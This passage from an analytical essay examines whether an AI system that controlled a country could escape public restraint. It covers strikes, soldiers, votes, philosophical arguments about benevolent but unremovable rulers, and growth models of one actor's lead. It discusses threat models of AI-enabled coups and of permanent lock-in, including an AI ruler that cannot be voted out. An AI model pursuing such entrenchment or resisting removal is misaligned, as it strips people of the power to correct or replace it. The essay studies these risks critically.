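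The comparison is now in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, repeated and extended the analysis and concluded that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Premise 5 depends on whether either method could succeed against a ruler with hardly any soldiers or workers to lose, not on which method is better.

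Nonviolent and violent resistance have both become less successful, even while governments still need labour and soldiers. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones had succeeded. For campaigns since 2010, the success rates were below 34 percent for nonviolent ones and about 8 percent for violent ones.

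In that article, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 percent of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3 percent after 2010. Organisers also relied too much on marches, which they could arrange quickly online, and too little on strikes. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) shifts the emphasis to governments, which had become better at defeating mass movements of all kinds, including armed ones. These governments pay off their inner circle, teach recruits that protesters work for foreign enemies, and divide the security forces so that one unit's defection doesn't spread to the rest.

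Governments take this trouble because they still need people to carry out their orders. When Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in Serbia in 2000, coal miners whose pits supplied about half of the country's electricity went on strike. Huge crowds later gathered at the parliament. According to Chenoweth, the police were ordered to fire on the demonstrators but pretended not to hear, and Milošević resigned.

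None of these campaigns opposed a ruler that had made nearly everyone richer. Their record can offer some evidence of what resistance might achieve against an AI system in control, but little evidence of whether many people would resist.

### Work, administration and custom

A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer can't replace the strikers. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept a reduced number of flights going, and the government decertified the strikers' union that October.

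In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden expect advanced AI to make such replacement possible almost everywhere. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one leader could take over all of these jobs. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect, and the leader could eventually replace even the people who helped in the takeover.

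The argument applies well before machines do everything, but unevenly, since office workers could lose their leverage while electricians kept theirs. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China because of the new coronavirus. Chenoweth reports in the 2020 article that the government closed all but three checkpoints. These workers were a small part of the labour force, but the city could not do without them in an epidemic. The technicians who maintain data centres and power lines might be in a similar position for years, and automation elsewhere would make them more important.

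A few hundred technicians could organise a strike more easily than ten million office workers, but the controlling system could also pay each technician a fortune. Their leverage would protect the public only if they chose to use it for that purpose.

Keeping people in jobs the economy no longer needs would not restore their leverage either. In *AI & Jobs*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht discusses a future in which most people still work but produce a shrinking share of output. If they went on strike, most production would continue.

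He is equally sceptical about boycotts by people who live on payments from the state or the AI's owners, since the payers could keep the money. A boycott would still hurt a company that sold to people with wages or savings. Foreign customers might keep some leverage after a country's own residents had lost theirs, but they would have less reason to use it.

Officials' power to refuse orders may disappear earlier than most other kinds of leverage, since so much of their work is paperwork that AI could do. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, points out that the need for so many people used to limit how closely a state could watch its population. AI can search camera footage, messages and bank records without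 so many people. The essay cites a 2019 index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance.

An official who refuses an order can also warn others about it. In Kapp's Berlin, everyone else learned from the refusals at the central bank that the new government was weak. If software had processed Kapp's payments, people would have had no such signal and would have found it harder to coordinate in the way Weingast describes.

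### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments already look for soldiers who will obey when others won't. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial later sent him to prison. His refusal made little difference because the government had enough other commanders to call on. They led their troops into the city, and the soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

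Automation would make it easier for a government to find enough people willing to act against protesters. Suppose a government has 10,000 soldiers and needs 5,000 of them to clear a capital of protesters. The order fails if more than half refuse. With autonomous weapons, 500 soldiers might be enough, and the order would then fail only if more than 95 percent refused. If 80 percent refused, the remaining 2,000 soldiers would be too few in the first case but four times as many as needed in the second. The government could also choose the 500 most loyal soldiers in advance and dismiss the rest.

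A government therefore does not need a fully robotic army to escape the restraint that soldiers provide. But the forum essay also argues that autonomous forces will still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. A small number of people would hold the remaining leverage, as with data centres.

Forethought proposes other obstacles to a coup. Military AI would come from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. AI systems would also follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. If this worked, they would sometimes refuse orders as Xu did, and for more predictable reasons. But protesters could not win them over the way they have won over young conscripts.

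A company that only wants to keep breaking a law can do so without an army of its own if the police stay away, and the country's dependence on its services may be enough to keep them away. The military part of premise 5 therefore matters most for a state that runs on AI, or for a company that expects the government to send troops.

### Mass armies and the right to vote

Soldiers may also have helped win the political rights that a controlling system would threaten. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. States that fought with mass armies needed millions of willing recruits, and could raise them more easily by offering political rights in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. In February 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, many women over 30, and men of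 19 who had served in the war.

Von Knebel expects automated warfare to end this bargain. Drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon, but they already reduce the number a state needs. Citizens who pay for wars through taxes might keep some influence, but they would lose that too if the state abolished taxes. Factory owners who needed educated workers had a similar reason to accept schools and wider rights, and AI could weaken that reason by reducing the need for such workers.

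Some historical cases don't fit this account well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. About a million black Americans served in the Second World War, yet southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until 1965. Von Knebel acknowledges that it is hard to generalise from so few cases with so many other possible causes.

People may keep the vote after the state stops needing them as soldiers, even if military service helped them win it. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It stopped drafting them two years later, and 18-year-olds can still vote. Britain and France also ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote. However, these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so the examples show only that a right can last after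 one of its original causes is gone.

Von Knebel also suggests that elites who no longer needed the public might still provide basic services to secure their power, as rulers in the Gulf states do. Such autocracies might be the most stable of all, because they would have popular support as well as control. This resembles the scenario of a generous provider, and the public might lose its leverage without ever trying to use it.

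### Leicht's delayed decline

As Hadshar's interviewer pointed out, democracies give the vote to people who contribute little to economic output, such as pensioners. People with severe disabilities have also gained legal rights in many countries, although some will never work or serve in an army. If rights depended only on people's leverage as workers or soldiers, we would expect these groups to have few of them.

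Leicht describes one common view, the "thin veneer", in which welfare and democracy survive only because workers could otherwise withdraw their labour or revolt. In the opposite view, the "deep utopia", people naturally share once there is enough for everyone. In favour of the second view, he notes that redistribution kept growing even as smaller, more technological armies replaced mass ones. If the thin-veneer view were right, redistribution should have shrunk, or at least stopped growing.

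His own position, the "thick veneer", is that institutions would work fairly well in the first years after full automation and then slowly decay. Laws and welfare systems tend to persist, and people who grew up with them believe in them. But much of that belief comes from shared experience. Most taxpayers today have worked, could lose their jobs and expect to grow old, so they can imagine needing the help they pay for. A small class of AI owners might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Once benefits or voting rights began to shrink, the public could not use strikes or boycotts to restore them.

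The example of pensioners, who keep their political rights after they stop working, is only partly reassuring. They live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and the officials who carry out election results belong to the same society. If nobody outside a small group had any leverage, pensioners would have no one to rely on.

Leicht's evidence for the decline is weaker than his explanation of how it would happen. His main example is the American government's cuts to foreign aid, which he uses to argue that rich people may stop paying for others even when the cost is small. But the people who lost that aid could not vote in American elections. A government that cut its own voters' incomes would face opposition at the polls, at least while elections still decided who governed.

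He also gives no date for the decline. "Quite some time" could mean ten years or two generations, which matters to a country that hopes to rebuild its institutions in the meantime. He recommends slowing automation where it outpaces those institutions, though he would rather improve them than restrict AI research.

### AI as a tool for organisers

Citizens can use AI too. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop where activists, technologists and social scientists discussed ways to do so. AI can collect and summarise information, draft messages and manage contact with supporters, leaving organisers more time to plan. In a 2025 talk, Chenoweth described a group in Russia that trained an algorithm on video from polling stations during municipal elections in 2018. The algorithm learned how voters normally move at a ballot box and flagged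 unusual movements, and the group found hundreds of cases of people stuffing in pre-marked ballots.

The workshop's participants thought that governments and other opponents of democracy movements had a head start in using AI. A report on an earlier workshop by Chenoweth warned that activists' slow adoption of AI may be widening the gap. The later workshop's participants agreed that AI cannot replace the personal relationships that hold a movement together. They advised movements to assume that someone is watching and to own as much of their AI infrastructure as possible, which would be difficult in a country where one controlling system supplied most of the computing power.

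Better organisation helps people withhold their labour together, but this gives them no leverage if their labour is not needed. AI could bring a million office workers out on strike on the same morning, and the strike would still fail if the offices could run without them. AI would help much more where people still have some other leverage. It could show voters how an election was stolen, or help the last few thousand essential workers agree on their demands before the system's owners bought them off one by one.

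### Which kinds of leverage last longest

Automation would weaken some kinds of leverage long before others, and some would last only if governments deliberately protected them.

| What people can withhold | When automation weakens it | What could preserve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office work and administrative obedience | Early, as software takes over records, payments and routine decisions | Laws that require a human official's approval for certain acts |
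| Skilled physical work | Later, when robots can maintain power lines, data centres and one another | Robots that stay expensive or unreliable |
| Military service | Gradually, with mass armies going first and maintenance crews last | Dividing military AI among several suppliers and commanders |
| Custom | When people have no income except what the system pays them | Wages, savings and foreign buyers |
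| Votes | Automation alone does not remove them | People or machines that will carry out the result against the system's wishes |

The dates are much less certain than the order. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Leicht expects AI's abilities to remain uneven and human work to keep its value for the foreseeable future. Automating physical work requires robots as well as better models. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but says robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

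Even if that progress came quickly, someone would have to build the robots, and people would do much of the early work. Premise 5 is therefore false today and likely to remain false for some years after AI can do most office jobs. During those years, most people could have lost the power to strike effectively, while a minority in power stations, chip factories and repair crews still had it. The public's leverage would then depend on whether those workers identified more with the public or with the system's staff.

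## Whether a generous ruler that cannot be removed does wrong

Suppose robots replace even those last workers, and the controlling system still treats everyone well. People are richer than their parents, pay no tax and are mostly content. This is hard to call a catastrophe, because a catastrophe normally has victims. People have lost all leverage over the system, but they might truthfully say they never needed any.

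Philosophers give several answers to this question, and a thought experiment helps to compare them. Anna and Ben live in neighbouring countries, each governed by an AI system that pays every adult $3,000 a month and runs good hospitals. Anna's country votes every four years on whether to keep its system, and has a fallback ready if the system loses. Ben's country has no such vote and no way to switch its system off. In fifty years neither system has mistreated anybody, and Anna's country has always voted to keep its own. Anna's daily life is the same as Ben's, so any complaint Ben has must be about something other than how his system has treated him.

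### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Ben is not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit revives the Roman idea that freedom means having no master, and uses the example of a slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, this slave would be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out an odd consequence of that view, which is that a slave who learned to stay on his master's good side would become freer as he got better at it. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at will, whether or not he ever does. Applied to Ben, the argument runs as follows:

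1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere at will in their important choices.
2. The system could stop Ben's income or refuse him treatment tomorrow, and nobody could prevent it.
3. Ben is therefore unfree, however well the system treats him.

Abolishing taxes does not remove the objection to a ruler that cannot be removed, because the ruler could still impose them again. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley wrote that a power that could make the lightly taxed American colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

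Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to superintelligent machines. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets, and Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Giving the AI a lasting wish to serve people would not make them free, because it could still harm them if it ever wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine.

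It is less clear that software no person controls can dominate people. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, allows that a state or a council can dominate people, provided it is an agent that pursues goals as circumstances change and knows what power it has. An AI with its own goals would probably qualify, but a payment program that followed fixed rules would not. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, is more concerned with inferiority, and thinks that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. On that view, Ben could complain of being inferior to the directors of a company that ran the system, but not to the AI itself.

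### Whether unused power is a harm

Critics of Pettit reply that the mere possibility of interference harms nobody. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus admitted that the general would have made him a little less safe, but found it absurd to say that his own freedom increased when the general gave up the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts the conclusion Gaus found absurd, and treats such cases as a sign that a society lacks safeguards.

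Pettit distinguishes power that somebody might one day gain over you from power that somebody already has. The first should worry you only as far as it is likely, while the second is already part of your situation. Anna's system might one day find a way to stop the elections, but Ben's already has unchecked power over him. The distinction does not fully answer Gaus, because the general already had his missiles. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a narrower account, in which a power to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a structural inequality of power. This would probably exclude the general but not the system.

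Ben also has to deal with the system every day, whereas nobody had to deal with the general that often. If he wants to publish an article criticising the hospitals, he may hesitate because his mother is in one. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ben has such a reason, even though no critic has ever come to harm.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a problem for Anna too. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. The slave does as he likes only because they let him, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him jointly. Anna's fellow voters resemble the masters, since people who can together dismiss the system could also gang up on her.

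Pettit answers that voters can act together only where they have a shared plan, and an election gives them a plan for removing a government but not for persecuting Anna. This understates the danger, since majorities have sometimes elected governments that promised to persecute a minority. Still, the difficulty of coordinating, which protects rulers from the public, also gives individuals some protection. A million voters would have to agree before they could hurt Anna, while Ben's system could hurt him at any time without anyone's help.

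The domination argument therefore identifies something Ben has already lost. It does not establish how much that loss matters compared with, for example, a cure for cancer, and Sparrow concedes that people might sometimes be wise to accept such a bargain.

### Tocqueville's mild despotism

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried about what a caring ruler would do to people's characters. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he describes a mild and far-sighted power that provides for people's security, meets their needs and manages their main concerns. It lets them enjoy themselves as long as they think of nothing else. He thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it tries to keep people in permanent childhood.

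Tocqueville's argument depends on two claims. The first is that people learn to govern themselves through practice, much of it in small everyday matters, and lose the ability when someone else decides everything. The second is that people who lose this ability are worse off, even if they are comfortable and do not miss it.

This argument counts against both countries in the thought experiment. Tocqueville did not think that choosing a ruler from time to time would preserve people's ability to think and act for themselves, and he expected people who had lost that ability to choose badly. If Anna has taken no part in public life beyond voting yes or no every four years, she may be little better at governing than Ben. Tocqueville still thought an elected power was infinitely preferable to one that answered to nobody. He considered oppression less degrading when people had chosen their ruler,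 because they could feel that they were obeying themselves.

Spain gives some reason to doubt that the ability disappears so easily. Francisco Franco ruled from 1939 until his death in 1975, and most Spaniards had never voted in a free national election before June 1977. Nearly four-fifths turned out, and by the end of 1978 they had approved a democratic constitution. But Franco never ran people's lives as thoroughly as Tocqueville's guardian would. Spaniards held jobs and ran businesses, and many had learned to organise in illegal unions and neighbourhood associations. People who lived on a controlling system's payments might have much less practice. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI may have lost some of their skill within months.

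People who no longer had to work would also have more time for politics than any earlier generation. Tocqueville wanted to leave part of a country's administration to bodies of private citizens. Ben's system could do this by letting residents run the schools and decide what to build, even if they sometimes decided badly. Letting voters remove a ruler is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this particular wrong.

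### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule, when they should have asked how to organise a state so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. His point also applies to generous rulers, because any ruler may make a serious mistake or change its aims, and people who cannot remove it may have to live with the result.

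India and China both used compulsion to slow population growth. India's government sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under heavy pressure. Voters removed Indira Gandhi's government that month, and the new one ended the coercive campaign. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and did not allow all couples a second child until 2016, although fertility had fallen below replacement level by the early 1990s. Chinese citizens could not vote out the party responsible. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Gandhi had postponed elections and then called the 1977 election herself, expecting to win.

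An example with invented numbers shows how much the power to remove a ruler might matter. Suppose that a good system has a 1 percent chance each year of going badly wrong. Once Ben's system goes wrong, it stays wrong, so his country can expect about 37 bad years in the first century. If Anna's country needs three years to notice the problem and replace its system, it can expect about 3 bad years.

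Voters make mistakes too. Suppose that in any good year they have a 5 percent chance of dismissing a system that was working well, and that five bad years follow each time. Anna's country would then have a little over 20 bad years in a century, which is still fewer than Ben's.

A more reliable system would reverse the result for the first century. If the yearly chance of going wrong were 0.1 percent, Ben's country could expect about 5 bad years in that century, while Anna's would still have about 20 because of its voters. But over a thousand years, about 37 percent of the years in Ben's country would be bad, compared with about 21 percent in Anna's. A ruler that nobody can remove therefore looks best over a short period, but its subjects cannot end its rule when that period is over.

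The best reply is that an AI might correct itself faster than voters correct politicians. It could run trials, ask people what they thought and change a policy within a week. This would help it correct mistakes about how to reach a goal, but not about which goals to pursue. Sparrow notes that if an AI's motives cannot change, its idea of people's interests is more likely to come to differ from their own. A system whose makers had permanently set its aims in 1800 might still be running an efficient slave economy. If its makers left the aims open to change, nobody could be sure what they would become. Carvalho's paper opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself.

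### Voting away the vote

Ben's grandparents may have chosen the system freely, perhaps because it was making them rich, as in Hadshar's scenario. Suppose that 80 percent of them voted for it, knowing that there would never be another vote. The case against treating this as consent has three steps:

1. A majority may bind the people it outvotes partly because they had an equal say and can try again later.
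2. A vote to end all voting takes away their chance to try again.
3. People who were not yet born had no say in the first place, so the vote does not bind them.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, which the sale would end. A majority that gives up its freedom to a ruler that cannot be removed also gives up the freedom of people who did not agree to it.

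Real votes of this kind have seldom been free. In November 1852, French voters approved a hereditary empire under Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte by about 7.8 million votes to 250,000. He had seized power in a coup a year earlier, and his soldiers had briefly jailed Tocqueville, then a member of parliament, for protesting.

The strongest reply is that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson objected to this in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that the living also benefit from what the dead built, and that letting laws expire would cause constant turmoil. Germany's 1949 constitution permanently bars later majorities from abolishing democracy by amendment.

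The German clause, however, limits later majorities so that they can keep choosing, whereas Ben's grandparents made a choice that ended all later ones. Another of Pettit's examples, which Simpson retells, shows the difference. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks for it back only on 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse a drink tonight, but only on the drinker's own terms. Anna's country has a similar arrangement, with up to four years' notice. Ben's grandparents permanently gave away a key that was partly Ben's.

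### The case for accepting such a ruler

Some philosophers would accept a ruler like Ben's if the results were good enough. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, Richard Arneson argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that things belong to people who are good for them. If this is true of political power, any right to a share of it depends on the results.

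Arneson mostly agrees that governments today must be democratic to be legitimate. His standard is also harder for a permanent ruler to meet than it sounds, because it compares forms of government over time and counts the risk of errors that nobody can correct. But if Ben's system still did better by that standard, the lack of a vote would not in itself make its rule illegitimate. Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy*, similarly argues in *Rights Theory, Democracy* that we should prefer whichever system gives more just results after counting its abuses and failures.

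In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg imagines an undemocratic meritocracy flourishing while the US Congress is stuck in partisan deadlock. He suspects that the usual appeals to popular sovereignty and equal participation would then begin to sound unconvincing.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) argues that people should sometimes want a ruler that can overrule them. In one example, rich and decadent humans decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury, and a friendly AI stops them only if it has the power to. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to. Parents dominate their children for good reasons, and anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God already accepts that being dominated is not always bad.

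These comparisons support Ben's system less than they seem to. Children grow up, and a court can remove them from abusive parents. God is perfectly good by definition, but nobody could establish that an AI is perfectly good. Luck is also not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

People also disagree about which results are good. Ben might prefer more wilderness and less wealth, or want religious schools that the system considers harmful. The political theorist Laura Valentini argues that democracy is itself a requirement of justice where people reasonably and deeply disagree about what is just. Arneson could answer that some views of justice are better than others, even if people disagree about them. This is true, but it does not justify letting the system's view always prevail over Ben's.

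If Ben's system is as good and popular as its defenders believe, it could adopt Anna's arrangement and expect to win every vote. It would lose only the power to stay when people wanted it gone, so it needs a reason to refuse. One reason, which Luck's aliens illustrate, is that voters might do something monstrous, but that justifies a power to block atrocities, not a power to rule forever. A system that could safely accept a vote and refuses one wrongs its subjects, even if it never treats them badly in any other way. If the system is a tool with no will of its own, the people who built it so that nobody could remove it are responsible for the wrong.

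### What an unused vote is worth

Liechtenstein has something like Anna's arrangement. It is one of the world's richest countries, its taxes are low, and its prince can veto laws and dismiss the government. In 2003, after the prince threatened to move to Austria if they rejected his proposals, voters approved constitutional changes that kept these powers but allowed a referendum to abolish the monarchy without his consent. In 2012, 76 percent of voters refused to limit his veto, and nobody has used the procedure for abolishing the monarchy. The procedure may still make the prince more careful with his veto, because he knows that voters can remove him.

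The thought experiment excludes this benefit by assuming that both systems behave equally well. It also excludes the benefit of correcting errors, since neither system has made any. Still, unlike Ben, Anna does not need the system's permission to live as she does, and she has repeatedly had the chance to reject it. Many people would give up some income for this, though few would give up a child's life-saving treatment.

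People choosing between the two countries at the start could not know that fifty good years lay ahead. For them, the vote would be a form of insurance. If keeping the fallback working took 2 percent of the payments in Anna's country, she would receive $60 a month less than Ben. If the system had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, as in the earlier example, the vote would spare her country about 15 bad years in the first century, even if voters sometimes dismissed a good system by mistake.

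## When the loss of restraint becomes permanent

Nobody has ever lived under a ruler like Ben's. Some real regimes have seemed immovable for decades and then collapsed within weeks, but premise 7 requires that a controlling system would not collapse this way. Premise 7 also depends on premise 1, because if a country's system has strong rivals, the country can hope to replace it with one of them.

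### A slow exit and no exit

For more than thirty years after leaving the Soviet Union, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania relied on operators in Moscow to keep their electricity grid stable. Their prime ministers agreed in 2007 to leave the network run from Moscow. The three countries then spent about €1.6 billion, most of it from the European Union, on new lines and stabilising equipment. In February 2025 they disconnected from Russia, ran on their own for a day and joined the continental European grid.

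Leaving took almost eighteen years, but nobody could prevent it. The governments could join the rest of Europe's grid and plan the move openly, and Russia did not control the people who built the lines.

Suppose instead that a single AI system ran the grid, the construction firms and the police in these countries and all their neighbours. An engineer who wanted to build a separate grid would have to order the cable from the system, which would already have read the plans. The public might be willing to endure ten years of power cuts, but the work could not begin without the system's cooperation. People in this hypothetical case would face lock-in, which no amount of sacrifice could end, rather than the costly reversal that the Baltic countries faced.

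Lock-in depends more on how unlikely a reversal is than on whether it is strictly impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a stable world dictatorship would destroy most of the future's expected value even if a successful revolution were still possible but very unlikely.

### How a lead could grow

A lead in AI is hard to keep while rivals can hire similar researchers and buy similar chips. It might become much easier to keep once AI does the research, because each better model would speed up work on the next. According to 80,000 Hours, one developer could entrench its lead this way if its competitors started far enough behind or if the first jump was large enough. If this feedback were weak, competitors would catch up.

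Ordinary compound growth shows how much time this could take. Suppose that one actor produces 10 percent of the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and has to reach 9 to 1 for the actor to hold 90 percent, which is an 81-fold increase. The ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year, so the time needed is

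ln 81 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 18.9 years.

The actor's share of world output passes half after about nine and a half years. Everyone else is about 75 percent richer at the end than at the beginning, so this could happen without anyone feeling a loss.

If the others copy what the leader does, they grow faster too, and the result changes a great deal:

| Yearly growth of everyone else | Years until the leader has half | Years until the leader has 90 percent |
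| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 27.5 | 54.9 |
| 30% | Never | Never |

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader could pull ahead even if everybody used the same technology. He considers a world with AGI, which here means AI and robots that can do both the intellectual and the physical work that people do now. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches

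*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after *t* years, where *k* sets the speed.

In an invented example, one economy starts at 60, the other starts at 40, and *k* is 0.001. The first initially grows at 6 percent a year and the second at 4 percent. After ten years they have reached 150 and 67, and the larger one has 69 percent of the total. After sixteen years they have reached 1,500 and 111, and its share is 93 percent. Soon afterwards the formula gives an infinite result, which no economy can reach, so it describes growth only until some limit takes over. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

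Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so a country with a quarter of world output, as the United States has now, would fall behind the others if they formed a bloc. To outgrow them, it would first need more than half of world output. Davidson finds this plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

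Such a country would still depend on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. Davidson thinks it could reduce its trade gradually, or accept a sharp but brief loss. If its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover.

Davidson is much less sure that the leader could stop others from copying it. American AI would earn the most where there were factories and workers for it to direct, and most of those are abroad. An American system might teach a German firm to build better robots, and Germany would then have both the robots and the ability to make more. The US government could prevent this only by forbidding American companies to make very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that outgrowing the world would take a large, coordinated effort. He thinks this effort might come from a group that had seized power, or from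 an American-led alliance that extended today's export controls on chips.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied in a comment that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets or be able to spy. That is a good answer for secrets inside a data centre, but it doesn't address the robots in Germany.

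Davidson also considers whether a single company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If the machines took a year to double, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years, and rivals would probably have caught up by then. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond AGI when the company began. He still calls the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

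Premise 1 requires much less than this. A company could supply most of one country's income and services while producing only a small share of the world's output. But people in that country could still buy from abroad, move abroad or ask a foreign government for help. The loss of restraint would probably be permanent only in something close to the situation Davidson describes.

### The gap between developers in late 2026

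No developer had a lead of that kind in late 2026. In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores from an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, so a government that wanted a model better than China's best had at least four American companies to choose from.

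The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. The research institute Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. It also finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by about four months.

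Other measures conflict. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, had matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. That same month, former White House adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. In the autumn, the best Chinese score on the LiveBench benchmark was 81.1, and Anthropic's best was 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put that gap at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

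A US government testing centre reached nearly the opposite conclusion about another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. It judged that the model was level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tests. A benchmark on which the leading models already score above 80 has little room left to show how far apart they are. The combined index had recently added harder tests, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

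Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back more than their country's abundant electricity helps them. She thinks Americans who see China catching up often mistake its ambitions for achievements.

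A seven-month lead that is harmless today could become decisive if economic growth speeds up, even if the lead gets no longer. Suppose a follower's economy traces the leader's path exactly, seven months late. If output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, the leader's economy is about 1 percent larger than the follower's. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger, and if output doubles every month, the leader's is 128 times as large.

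These rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, as 80,000 Hours notes, so the true leader may be further ahead than it appears. Even so, having four or more close competitors in one country is very different from the situation premise 1 describes. The rankings cannot show whether the competition would stay this close once AI did nearly all AI research.

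Policy could also reduce the competition. Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they can slow down without falling behind. A larger lead might well make AI development easier to restrain, but it would also remove some of the outside competitors that could one day help a country escape from the AI system controlling it.

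### How AI could remove the usual causes of collapse

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for premise 7 in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that an AI-run institution strong enough to defend itself could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. One way to judge this claim is to look at how past regimes fell and ask what AI would change.

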